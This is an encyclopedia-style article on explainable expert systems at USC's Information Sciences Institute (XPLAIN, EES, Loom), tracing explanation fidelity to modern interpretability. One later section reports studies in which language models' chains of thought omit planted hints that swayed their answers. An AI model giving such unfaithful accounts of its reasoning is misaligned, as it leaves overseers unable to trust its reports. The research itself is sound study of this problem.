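# Knowledge representation and explainable expert systems at the USC Information Sciences Institute

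## Expert systems that could not justify their advice, and the XPLAIN program

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) is a computer science research center of the University of Southern California (USC), in Marina del Rey. From the 1980s onward, several of its researchers built AI systems on explicit knowledge, meaning facts and methods stored in a form that a program can look up, reason with and translate into English. Such a program can answer questions about its advice, and its maintainers can see what needs correcting.

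Much of the work concerned expert systems, programs that ask the user for the facts of a case, apply knowledge their builders collected from human experts, and print a recommendation. Many early ones were medical. MYCIN, at Stanford University, advised physicians on treating infections, and INTERNIST made diagnoses in internal medicine.

The ISI systems also rely on a concept hierarchy, which arranges concepts from general to specific so that whatever is true of a general concept also applies to those beneath it. If "high blood calcium" is beneath "finding", a method for dealing with findings also covers high blood calcium, and nobody has to write a separate one.

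| System | Main people | Place and period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPLAIN | William Swartout | MIT, published 1981 and 1983 | Writing an expert system and keeping the reasons for its design |
| Explainable Expert Systems (EES) | Swartout, Johanna Moore, Cécile Paris | ISI, from the mid-1980s | Justifying advice in dialogue |
| Loom | Robert MacGregor | ISI, from the late 1980s | Classifying concepts automatically |
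| EXPECT | Yolanda Gil, Swartout | ISI, 1990s | Helping people add and correct knowledge |
| Soar | Paul Rosenbloom, with John Laird and Allen Newell | Begun at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, later partly at ISI | Modeling the fixed structures of a mind |
| Sigma | Rosenbloom | USC's Institute for Creative Technologies, 2010s | A later architecture of the same kind |

XPLAIN comes first on the list, although strictly speaking it is not ISI work. Swartout did the research at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science and had already moved to ISI when he first published it in 1981. ISI issued the long account, *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), in its reprint series, with a note that the research dated from his time at MIT.

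### What early expert systems could explain

The simplest way to make a program explain itself is to store the answers in advance. Swartout called this canned text, and an ordinary error message is an example. If somebody changes the code but forgets to update the text, the explanation may no longer match what the program does. The programmer also has to foresee every question. Since the computer has no model of what the text means, it cannot suggest an analogy or explain the same step in more or less detail.

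The alternative was to translate the program, or a trace of what it had just done, into English. MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN group, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question, at first in the programming language LISP. The group saw that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

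*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a worked example from MYCIN, which kept a history tree of each goal it had pursued and the rules it had tried. MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in the hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN prints the goal one step up the tree, finding the category of the organism, and the rule that connects the question to it. Under this rule, if the organism has a certain stain, shape and oxygen tolerance, and the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, finding the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree, to another rule for the oxygen tolerance and to the physician's answer to question 11 for the stain.

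Swartout had built a comparable facility for the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. An explanation translated from code, unlike canned text, always matches the program, but it also includes all the bookkeeping. For a patient with myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, the advisor reported adding myxedema to one list, removing it from another, setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and then adding myxedema to a third list. A physician had to guess from this that the dose was about to fall by a third. When a user asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The answer did not explain what calcium has to do with the drug.

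### Description and justification

In the spring of 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the old advisor and to voice any questions that occurred to them. He answered them himself, taped the sessions and read the transcripts. The questions fell into three groups:

- **Method.** One user asked how the program calculated its "body store goal", which was lower than the user had expected.
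- **Reasons.** Another asked why the program wanted a temporary reduction. Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.
- **The program's own wording.** A third could not tell whether "stable" kidney function meant normal function or merely unchanging function.

The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyze them, so they are evidence that such questions arise but give little indication of how often. Explanations translated from the program's code could already answer questions about method. Swartout designed XPLAIN to answer requests for reasons, and did not address confusion over wording.

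A user who asks for reasons needs a justification, which explains why a step is reasonable, and not just a description of the step. Swartout thought programs lacked justifications because programmers use the justifying knowledge while writing a program but leave it out, since the program runs without it. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The old advisor's code, for example, lowered the dose when calcium was high but did not include the medical reason, which the programmer had known.

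William Clancey came to much the same view of MYCIN when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of the rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but the rule includes neither fact, so a user could not learn them by typing WHY. The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to explain. The program considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial because someone had written a rule's clauses in that order, and it tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them.

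### How XPLAIN wrote a program and kept its reasons

Swartout's idea was to have a computer write the expert system and record the reasoning that is lost when a human programmer does it. XPLAIN contains a program writer that derives a working expert system from two separate stores of knowledge. One is the domain model, which holds descriptive facts, such as what causes what, and the other is the domain principles, which are general methods for achieving goals.

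Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but its toxic dose is not far above its useful dose. One toxic effect is increased automaticity, a greater tendency for other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Several pacemakers working at once can set off ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. The domain model represents this as a causal chain in which increased digitalis increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation. High calcium or low potassium in the blood also increases automaticity. Swartout compared these facts to what students learn in the classroom years of medical school. They describe what happens in a patient, but not what a physician should do about it.

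The principle for anticipating toxicity supplies the missing procedure. It has three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate drug toxicity.
- **Domain rationale:** a pattern to look for in the domain model, namely a finding that causes some dangerous deviation which an increased level of the drug also causes.
- **Prototype method:** if the finding exists, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it.

The derivation then runs as follows.

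1. The program writer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into more specific goals, among them "anticipate toxicity".
2. It finds the principle whose goal matches. If several match, it takes the most specific.
3. It searches the domain model for the pattern in the domain rationale. "Finding" is a variable, and through the concept hierarchy it can stand for anything beneath "finding". In the simplified example there are two matches, high calcium and low potassium, both with ventricular fibrillation as the dangerous deviation.
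4. It makes one copy of the prototype method for each match and fills in the variables. One copy reduces the dose of digitalis for high calcium, the other for low potassium.
5. It treats the new steps as goals in their turn, and carries on until only built-in operations such as multiplication are left.

The two copies do not specify what to do when a patient has both conditions, so the program writer treats this case as another goal. It uses a principle that runs the checks one after the other, so that each can lower the dose. The principle applies only if neither finding causes the other, because otherwise a single underlying problem would lower the dose twice. The effects of the two findings must also be at least additive, and each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could push the dose below zero.

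The program writer stores the whole derivation as a tree, with the principle and the match behind each step. Swartout called this design record the refinement structure. When the program asks for the patient's potassium level and the physician types "why?", the explanation routines find the current step in the design record. They state the goal above it, put the domain rationale into English with the matching facts filled in, and finish with the step itself. The physician reads that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. More digitalis also increases automaticity, so the system reduces the dose if it observes low potassium. If the physician's next "why?" is about calcium, the answer is shorter and notes the similarity to potassium. Labels in the principles mark bookkeeping steps as relevant to programmers,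 and the routines omit those steps from explanations for physicians.

The same machinery can explain a calculation after the fact. Swartout's example is a patient with a calcium level of 13, against a threshold of 11. The program concludes that calcium is high and multiplies the dose by a constant:

new dose = old dose × reduction constant = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

XPLAIN can justify the direction of this change but not its size, because the causal links in the domain model carry no numerical weights. The program prompts the developer for any weight it needs. A physician can therefore learn why the dose fell, but not why it fell by a fifth when the old advisor would have cut it by a quarter. Swartout also conceded that the routines could not explain the conditions for combining reductions, although whether two effects add up is clearly a medical question.

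XPLAIN reimplemented major portions of the old advisor. Swartout compared its explanations with the old ones and judged the new ones better, but he reported no trial in which physicians judged them. He credited the improvement more to the design record than to advances in generating English. The editors of a 1984 reprint of Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* drew the same lesson about representation and noted that his programs had influenced later AI research on explanation.

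### The myxedema error

Writing the principles also exposed a medical mistake. The old advisor classed myxedema as a sensitivity, alongside high calcium and low potassium. When Swartout's team wrote the domain model, they realized that the effect of myxedema did not add to the others in the way required for combining reductions. They went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the excretion of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. Myxedema does not make the heart more sensitive, and it belonged in the part of the program that models how fast the body clears the drug.

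People made this discovery, not XPLAIN, but they made it because the method required them to explain why each factor belonged where it did. It is a single case, but a good one, because the old program had been giving advice on the wrong basis and no one had noticed from its output.

A recorded reason can still be wrong. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) called the rule explanations of the 1970s "post-hoc design rationales". They help a later reader understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but they do not prove the rule correct. XPLAIN's record is not post hoc in that sense, because the program writer derived the program from the same statements that the explanation uses. But people supplied those statements. If Swartout had entered myxedema as an additive cause of automaticity, XPLAIN would have produced a fluent justification of the old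 mistake.

### Explaining a finished program from the bottom up

XPLAIN can only justify programs that it has written itself. Swartout considered the far more convenient option of taking any existing program and working back from the code to the principles behind it, but he saw two obstacles. The analyzer would need its own domain model and principles, similar in size and scope to XPLAIN's, because the code alone does not contain them. It would also have to infer the principles rather than deduce a program from them as XPLAIN does, and more than one set of principles might fit the same program. Since assembling the knowledge takes most of the effort, and writing the program is fairly easy once the knowledge exists, he concluded that working top-down, from principles to code, had an advantage.

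That argument is about effort, and it assumes that the builder has a choice. The builder of a trained neural network has none, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights and no program writer leaves a record of goals and principles. Mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) defines as explaining the behavior of neural networks by their internal representations and computations, has to start from the finished network. This resembles Swartout's problem, but the resemblance is not evidence that his work influenced the field. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues name neuroscience as the inspiration for the field's search for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behavior.

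Méloux and colleagues tested directly for the ambiguity that Swartout expected. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the field's own criteria single out one explanation. They trained a very small network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and enumerated the candidate explanations. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behavior perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement them. They found 159 perfect fits, including some for each algorithm.

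As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues stress, and explanations of a language model might be better constrained. A theoretical result points the other way. Researchers often test an explanation by mapping a network's internal states onto the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with no limit on how complicated the mapping may be, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Whether such a test can rule out a wrong explanation therefore depends largely on the limits researchers place on the mapping.

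*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in real language models. It reports many structurally distinct circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but finds them functionally interchangeable. If so, the ambiguity is more about where a computation happens than what it is.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small models on two-step questions, such as one that requires getting from the Eiffel Tower to France before answering "Paris". Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their values from the first step alone made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident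 in its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at the data, so the link with confidence is tentative and needs further testing.

The best evidence on the other side comes from asking for less. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, confirm that behavior does not fix the mechanism. Of 30 small networks that all performed a task with perfect accuracy, ten needed two hidden units to carry the relevant information, nineteen needed three and one needed four. But they also work out when experiments can settle a specific claim about a mechanism. Let D\* be the information that each trial gives, under the best choice of experiments, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D\* is zero, no number of trials will help. Otherwise a test with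 error rate α that is sure to confirm the claim needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D\*

trials. With an error rate of 5% and a D\* of 0.01, for example, that is about 300. He and colleagues registered claims about seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, with the expected cost of each, and certified 220 of 223. A typical claim is that some set of at most two components carries the answer. Such a claim can be true, and certifiably so, even when several different sets would do.

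Swartout's expectation of ambiguity has held up well, but bottom-up explanation can still be useful as long as researchers don't treat the first circuit that works as the only explanation. His point about the analyzer's knowledge is partly right. A researcher who starts from a candidate algorithm has to supply that algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues observe that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to test. Researchers also rely on knowledge in the form of assumptions. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, lists several that they often leave unstated, such as the assumption that the components they alter account for every causal pathway. But researchers can establish something about one circuit without a model of everything the network has learned, so the analyzer can work with much less knowledge than Swartout supposed if the question is narrow.

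Even a unique and certified circuit would be a description in Swartout's sense. If researchers found the circuit a network uses to lower a digitalis dose when calcium is high, they would know what the network computes. They could also find the reason for the lower dose only if training had put something about automaticity into the weights, and a network can get the dose right without it, as the old Digitalis Advisor did.

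## Explainable Expert Systems: planning explanations from a design record

At ISI, Swartout worked with Johanna Moore, Cécile Paris and others to turn the idea behind XPLAIN into a general framework called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). As in XPLAIN, a program writer derived the expert system from a domain model and a set of general methods. Swartout, Paris and Moore (1991) note in *Explanations in knowledge systems* that the work was part of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Strategic Computing Initiative.

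The project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems* by Paris, names three flaws in the expert systems of the time. Their rules mixed domain facts, problem-solving methods and terminology, so explanations were confusing and a small change could affect many rules. The systems had no design record. They also produced explanations from templates or canned text, so a user who did not understand an explanation could not get a different one. XPLAIN had already supplied a design record and separated facts from methods. EES separated them further and could also hold a conversation with the user.

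### From "enhance maintainability" to "replace setq with setf"

The main prototype was the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which recommends improvements to the style of Common Lisp programs. It does not try to determine what a program is for. The user submits the program and chooses whether to improve its readability, maintainability or both.

One of PEA's recommendations is to replace the command "setq" with "setf". Both store a value, but setq can store it only in a simple variable, a storage location named by a symbol such as "x". Setf can also store it in a location that a function picks out, such as the first half of a pair of values. The term for these locations in PEA's domain model is "generalized variables". A conventional expert system would have contained only the rule "replace setq with setf" and could not have justified it.

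In EES the general methods are plans. Each plan has a capability description, which is a structured statement of the goal the plan can achieve, and a sequence of steps for achieving it. The program writer looks for a plan whose capability description matches the current goal. If no plan matches, it reformulates the goal by replacing it with an equivalent goal or set of goals. For the setf recommendation, the derivation runs as follows.

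1. The first goal is to enhance maintainability. Maintainability is beneath "characteristic" in the concept hierarchy, so the goal matches the plan for enhancing any characteristic of a program. The program writer fills in the variable, a step called specialization, and gets the goal "apply transformations that enhance maintainability".
2. No plan matches this goal. According to the domain model, all transformations are either local, meaning that one expression is enough to show whether they apply, or distributed, meaning that the program must look in several places. The program writer splits the goal into one for each kind. This is a covering reformulation.
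3. No plan matches the goal for local transformations either. But the domain model defines a transformation that enhances maintainability as one whose new construct has a more general use than the old one. The program writer puts this definition into the goal, which is a redescription.
4. There is still no match, because no plan can apply a whole set of transformations. An individualization reformulation produces a separate goal for each transformation that fits the definition, including setq-to-setf.
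5. Plans exist for these goals. They go through the user's program one expression at a time and apply the transformation wherever the old construct appears.

The program writer records each step, including the type of reformulation and the parts of the domain model it used. In XPLAIN, medical facts entered the derivation through a pattern attached to each principle. In EES, most facts enter through reformulations, so the design record shows where each one affected the design. For example, the redescription contains the reason for preferring setf.

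### Planning an explanation

Many text generators of the 1980s relied on schemata, which are scripts for the usual order of a certain kind of text. A schema can produce a coherent paragraph, but it does not include the purpose of each part. If the user does not understand the explanation, the program cannot identify which purpose was not achieved or find another way to achieve it.

The EES text planner starts from a discourse goal, which describes what the explanation should achieve, for example that the user knows a concept or is willing to make a change. It then searches a library of plan operators. Moore and Paris (1991) say in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that they derived these operators from explanations people give naturally. Each operator lists its effect, the conditions for using it, and its subgoals. The essential subgoal is called the nucleus, and any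 supporting subgoals are called satellites, which may be required or optional. In the operator for getting a user to do something, the nucleus is to recommend the action, and the two optional satellites are to persuade the user to do it and to make sure the user can.

When several operators fit, the planner chooses among them using the dialogue history and a user model, which lists what the user knows and wants. It also considers how specific each operator is and whether the operator depends on assumptions about the user. It then breaks the subgoals down until it reaches single acts, such as informing or recommending, which the text generator Penman turns into English. If a sentence needs a concept that the user model does not list as known, the planner adds a subgoal to define it.

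The planner saves the finished text plan in the dialogue history, along with the assumptions it made and the other strategies it could have used. EES thus keeps a design record of each explanation as well as of the expert system. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) used the explanation records to interpret follow-up questions and to clarify explanations that users had misunderstood.

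### A conversation with the Program Enhancement Advisor

Paris traces a conversation in which the user chooses maintainability and PEA recommends replacing one use of setq with setf. The planner leaves out the optional satellites, so PEA prints only the recommendation.

When the user types "Why?", persuasion becomes the discourse goal. The persuasion operator needs a goal that the user shares and that the replacement helps to achieve. The planner finds six candidates in the design record, from "apply the setq-to-setf transformation" up to "enhance the program". The user evidently shares two of them, enhancing the program and enhancing its maintainability, and the planner chooses the more specific one. PEA's answer, which is accurate but tells the user very little, is that it is trying to enhance maintainability by applying transformations that enhance maintainability, and that setq-to-setf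 is one of them.

The user types "Why?" again. This could mean at least three things:

- Why does setq-to-setf enhance maintainability?
- Why apply transformations in order to enhance maintainability?
- Why enhance maintainability at all?

MYCIN would have taken the question to be about the next higher goal, because its WHY command always moved up one goal. Most people would take it to be about the statement they had just read. The EES planner interprets it the same way, using the text plan to look up that statement. It then finds the redescription in the design record, and PEA explains that such transformations replace a construct with one that has a more general use. Setf can assign a value to any generalized variable, while setq can assign one only to a simple variable.

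Next the user asks what a generalized variable is, and PEA gives a definition from the domain model. The user replies "Huh?", which does not identify the problem. The dialogue history records that the last explanation was a definition, so the planner tries another strategy and gives an example. PEA explains that the two halves of a Lisp pair are generalized variables, each named by a function.

Moore and Paris show the same recommendation with a different text plan. This time PEA recommends setf and contrasts it with setq in a single reply, so the user does not have to ask again for the reason. The reply also defines "generalized variable" because the user model does not list the term as known.

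### Fidelity, and what the guarantee covers

Moore and Paris list nine requirements for an explanation facility. It should draw on several kinds of knowledge, produce natural text, respond to follow-up questions, have more than one way of answering, and take account of the user and the earlier conversation. It should also be easy to extend, work across subjects, and improve its own strategies with experience, although Moore and Paris describe no mechanism for this improvement.

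The first requirement on their list is fidelity, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning, or people will have no grounds to trust it. Moore and Paris conclude that a program must produce its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems, which rules out templates and canned text.

Paris goes further, writing that EES's explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate" and reflect any change to the system because EES generates them from the underlying knowledge. She is partly right, since EES protects against explanations that no longer match the program, provided the program writer and the text planner work correctly. If a builder removes the definition that connects maintainability with generality, the program writer can no longer derive the setf recommendation from it, and the explanation that used the definition disappears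 too. An explanation written in advance might have remained after the change.

Like XPLAIN, EES does not protect against false knowledge. The builders chose the definition behind PEA's argument for setf, so the explanation can accurately report PEA's reasoning and still be wrong about Lisp. Paris concedes in a footnote that some readers may not think setf makes a program easier to maintain, but she argues that seeing the rationale is especially important in such cases because it helps the user understand the recommendation. That is a reasonable defense of explanation, since a programmer who can see the definition can reject it.

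Even a faithful explanation made up of true statements can omit the one a user needed. Some selection is unavoidable. The knowledge base contains many differences between setq and setf, for example, and PEA mentions the one that matters for the goal. The planner also relies on a user model that its designers did not assume to be complete or correct, and it uses rules of thumb to interpret an ambiguous "why?", so it can accurately answer a question the user did not ask.

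The evidence that the explanations helped anyone is thin. Paris lists three demonstration-size systems: PEA; a prototype for diagnosing faults in local area networks, built with the computer company DEC; and a prototype for cardiologists in intensive care, built with Cedars-Sinai hospital. Moore and Paris add one for faults in a space station, and report that they could reuse many of the plan operators from one subject to the next. Researchers elsewhere, including a group at the German research center DFKI, adopted the text planner. However, the final report includes no study with users, so it supports the claim that EES could produce such conversations, but not that they helped people understand or judge the advice better.

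### Should an explanation follow the reasoning?

Michael Wick and William Thompson thought that explanations tied to a program's reasoning mostly suited the engineers who maintained it. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argued that an effective explanation for other users often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and bring in further knowledge. They proposed a separate problem-solving process that builds its own "line of explanation".

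Wick's *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994) describes this as reconstructing "plausible connections" between parts of the original reasoning. He compares it to how human experts, who often cannot remember how they solved a problem, combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as textbook knowledge. Wick suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may partly account for the quality of human explanations. It would also let engineers solve a problem with a method too complicated for users to follow and explain the result with a simpler one. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, by Kühn and Birk at DFKI, applied the approach to manufacturing plans without using the trace of how the program had found them.

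The two sides had much in common. Paris, Wick and Thompson wrote a workshop paper together in 1988 on the line of reasoning and the line of explanation. Wick also counted Moore and Swartout among the researchers who treated explanation as a separate problem, as the EES text planner does. The two sides differed over whether the explanation could depart from the knowledge that had produced the advice. The fidelity requirement amounts to a reply to Wick and Thompson, although Moore and Paris did not address it to them. If the explanation comes from different knowledge, a user cannot be sure that it describes the program.

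A reconstructive explainer with a good textbook might have given the physician the correct medical reason for a lower dose, leaving the myxedema error in the old Digitalis Therapy Advisor hidden. Wick expected reconstruction to reveal some errors, since an attempt to justify a learned rule may turn up exceptions to it. That can happen when the attempt fails, but here it would have succeeded. Anyone who needs to check or repair a program should therefore want explanations that match its actual reasoning. A user who only needs to know whether the conclusion is sound may be better served by an independent argument for it, as long as nobody presents that argument as the program's own reasoning.

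In 1998, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues criticized both approaches in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*. Developers had been slow to adopt frameworks like EES, probably because they had to write more abstract knowledge than the reasoning seemed to need. Reconstruction repeated much of the work that the expert system had already done. They proposed a second representation, designed only for communication, which the expert system fills in as it reasons. They built one for a program that recommends computer security measures. The program used a five-part relation between a defense, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage and the damage that would disable it. The second representation reduces this to "defense prevents damage".

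This is easier to add to an existing program, but people write the rules that connect the two representations, so the explanation could stop matching the reasoning if somebody changes only one of them. Barzilay and colleagues also acknowledged that, because the second representation does not follow the program's reasoning, their method did not seem well suited to answering "Why are you asking?", a question MYCIN could answer in the 1970s.

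In *Requirements for Conceptual Representations of Explanations* (2017), Horacek considered the EES strategy a success for expert systems but unpromising for programs that reason much less like people. He rated neural networks the hardest to explain because the levels between input and output had no clear conceptual meaning.

### The stated reasoning of language models

Language models are neural networks, but they can produce explanations in fluent English. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately states what influenced the answer. Faithfulness closely resembles fidelity, but there is no sign that EES directly influenced the idea. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) does not mention EES in its review of earlier research.

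EES's explanations are faithful because of how it builds them, whereas researchers have to measure the faithfulness of a language model's chain of thought afterwards. A common test is to plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as the user's opinion of the right answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young reports that Chen and colleagues used this test and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

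Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. These figures depend partly on the grader, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

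*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning text with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had an effect. Only the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, only the final answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. PEA's first reply also left out its reasons, but the user could get them from the design record by asking.

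Large models do better on another test. Researchers ask a model how the input would have to change for its prediction to change, then make that edit and check whether the prediction changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. This is consistent with Young's result about size, because a model may be good at predicting what would change its answer and still fail to mention a hint that changed it.

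None of these tests can replace a design record. The hint test covers only the influence that the researchers planted, and a chain of thought that mentions the hint may be wrong about everything else. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that current measures mostly assess the reasoning a model puts into words, and may miss computation that affects the answer but never appears in the text. There may not even be a single line of reasoning for the text to match. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. Researchers can instead look inside the network for something to check explanations against, as Lindsey, Gurnee and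 colleagues (2025) did in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the circuits may also have more than one interpretation.

A model writes its chain of thought before the answer and may use it, so the chain is not simply a reconstruction of the kind Wick proposed. Young cites experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely from task to task. In the method closest to EES, which Young attributes to Lyu and colleagues, the model translates a question into a program or other symbolic steps, and running those steps produces the answer. This guarantees that the steps are faithful to how the answer was produced, but not that the model's stated reasons for choosing them are faithful. Like EES, the method works only for questions that people or models can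 put into symbolic form.

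## Loom and EXPECT: classifying concepts and finding missing knowledge

The program writer in EES could match the goal "enhance maintainability" to a plan for enhancing any characteristic because maintainability was under "characteristic" in the concept hierarchy. Loom, which ISI began developing in 1986 with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), automatically places concepts in such a hierarchy based on their definitions. EXPECT, which Swartout and Yolanda Gil built on Loom in the 1990s, uses the same kind of inference to find knowledge that an expert system still lacks.

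### Definitions, assertions and the classifier

Loom descends from the semantic networks of the 1970s, which represented concepts as nodes in a diagram and relationships as links between them. *The Description Logic Handbook*, by Baader, McGuinness and colleagues, explains that these networks had no precise meaning, so two systems could behave differently even when their links had the same names. Systems such as KL-ONE gave concepts formal definitions, and researchers now call languages of this kind description logics.

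*Retrospective on Loom* (MacGregor, 1999) says that ISI and the research company BBN built the first classifier for a KL-ONE-style system in the early 1980s. A much faster successor, NIKL, followed. *The Loom Knowledge Representation Language* (MacGregor and Bates, 1987) says that NIKL's users asked for so many extensions that the designers decided to start again and built Loom.

Loom separates definitions from assertions. A definition gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for belonging to a concept, while an assertion is a statement about an individual, such as "Clyde is a white elephant". MacGregor and Bates also designed Loom to represent defaults and general truths that are not definitions, such as "living people have heads". The default that elephants are gray applies only when nobody has asserted an elephant's color, so it does not apply to Clyde.

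The classifier works out subsumption between concepts and decides which concepts each individual belongs to. Borgida and Patel-Schneider, in *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic*, define subsumption in terms of possible worlds, which are the different ways of assigning individuals to concepts and relations. If C(w) is the set of individuals that belong to concept C in world w, then D subsumes C when

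C(w) ⊆ D(w) for every possible world w.

Even if all the mothers in a knowledge base happen to be doctors, "doctor" does not subsume "mother", because the definitions allow for a mother who is not a doctor.

MacGregor illustrates both jobs with a family example. Person-with-Sons means a person with at least one male child, and Person-with-Two-Sons means a person with exactly two. The classifier places the second concept beneath the first from the definitions alone. A user then asserts that Fred is a person, that Sandy is Fred's child and that Sandy is male, and the classifier adds Fred to Person-with-Sons. If the user later retracts the assertion that Sandy is male, Loom removes Fred from Person-with-Sons. Loom also updates the hierarchy when someone changes a definition, which MacGregor said only one other classifier allowed.

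### Why Loom misses some conclusions

Subsumption in Loom's language is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of definitions, whether one subsumes the other. A classifier for the language therefore cannot be both certain to finish and complete, where "complete" means that it finds everything that follows from what it has been given.

One source of the trouble is a construct for stating that two chains of relations lead to the same individuals, for example that the lawyers of a person's friends are also the lawyers of that person's employers. Borgida and Patel-Schneider report that adding such equalities can make subsumption undecidable where it was previously solvable in quadratic time (proportional to the square of the input size). Schmidt-Schauß (1988), in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable*, proved undecidability for KL-ONE using such equalities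 and a few basic operators. *Decidable Reasoning in Terminological KR Systems* cites a similar result for NIKL, whose construct Loom adopted and extended.

Designers responded in different ways. The German system KRIS had a complete reasoner that could take an inordinate amount of time. AT&T's CLASSIC restricted the language, allowing these equalities only for relations with a single value. Loom's designers kept the expressive language and accepted that the classifier would miss some conclusions, as long as those it drew were correct. For example, the 1987 classifier could not infer that being one's parent's only child is the same as having no siblings.

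Loom's query processor, which answers questions about individuals, misses more than the classifier because its designers wanted it to be fast. MacGregor's example uses letters, but it is easier to follow with students and employees in their place:

- A supervised employee is an employee with at least one supervisor, and a supervised student is a student with at least one.
- A trainee is a kind of supervised student.
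- Anyone who is both a student and an employee is a trainee.
- Fred is a student and an employee.

It follows that Fred is a trainee, so he has a supervisor and is therefore a supervised employee. The query processor confirms that Fred is an employee and a supervised student, but it returns "unknown" when a user asks whether he is a supervised employee.

The query processor makes only three checks to decide whether an individual belongs to a concept. It looks for an assertion that the individual belongs to the concept or to one beneath it, tests the parts of the concept's definition, and tests the conditions of any rule that concludes membership in the concept. For "supervised employee" it therefore has to establish that Fred has a supervisor, but the rule it needs concludes that he is a trainee and contains nothing about supervisors. The classifier works forward from the facts. When it is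 switched on, Loom derives that Fred is a trainee, then that he has a supervisor, and adds him to the supervised employees, so the query processor can look up the answer.

### MacGregor's defense, and the mistakes he admitted

Borgida and Patel-Schneider thought a major difficulty with deliberately incomplete reasoning was telling users what the system would infer, so that they could build dependable software on it. MacGregor's answer was to keep the shortcuts simple. For instance, his team was tempted to let Loom's production rules, which trigger actions when their conditions hold, reuse conclusions already stored for other rules. Loom would then have found that Fred was a supervised employee only if some other rule happened to check for supervised students. The team rejected the idea because this behavior would have seemed unpredictable.

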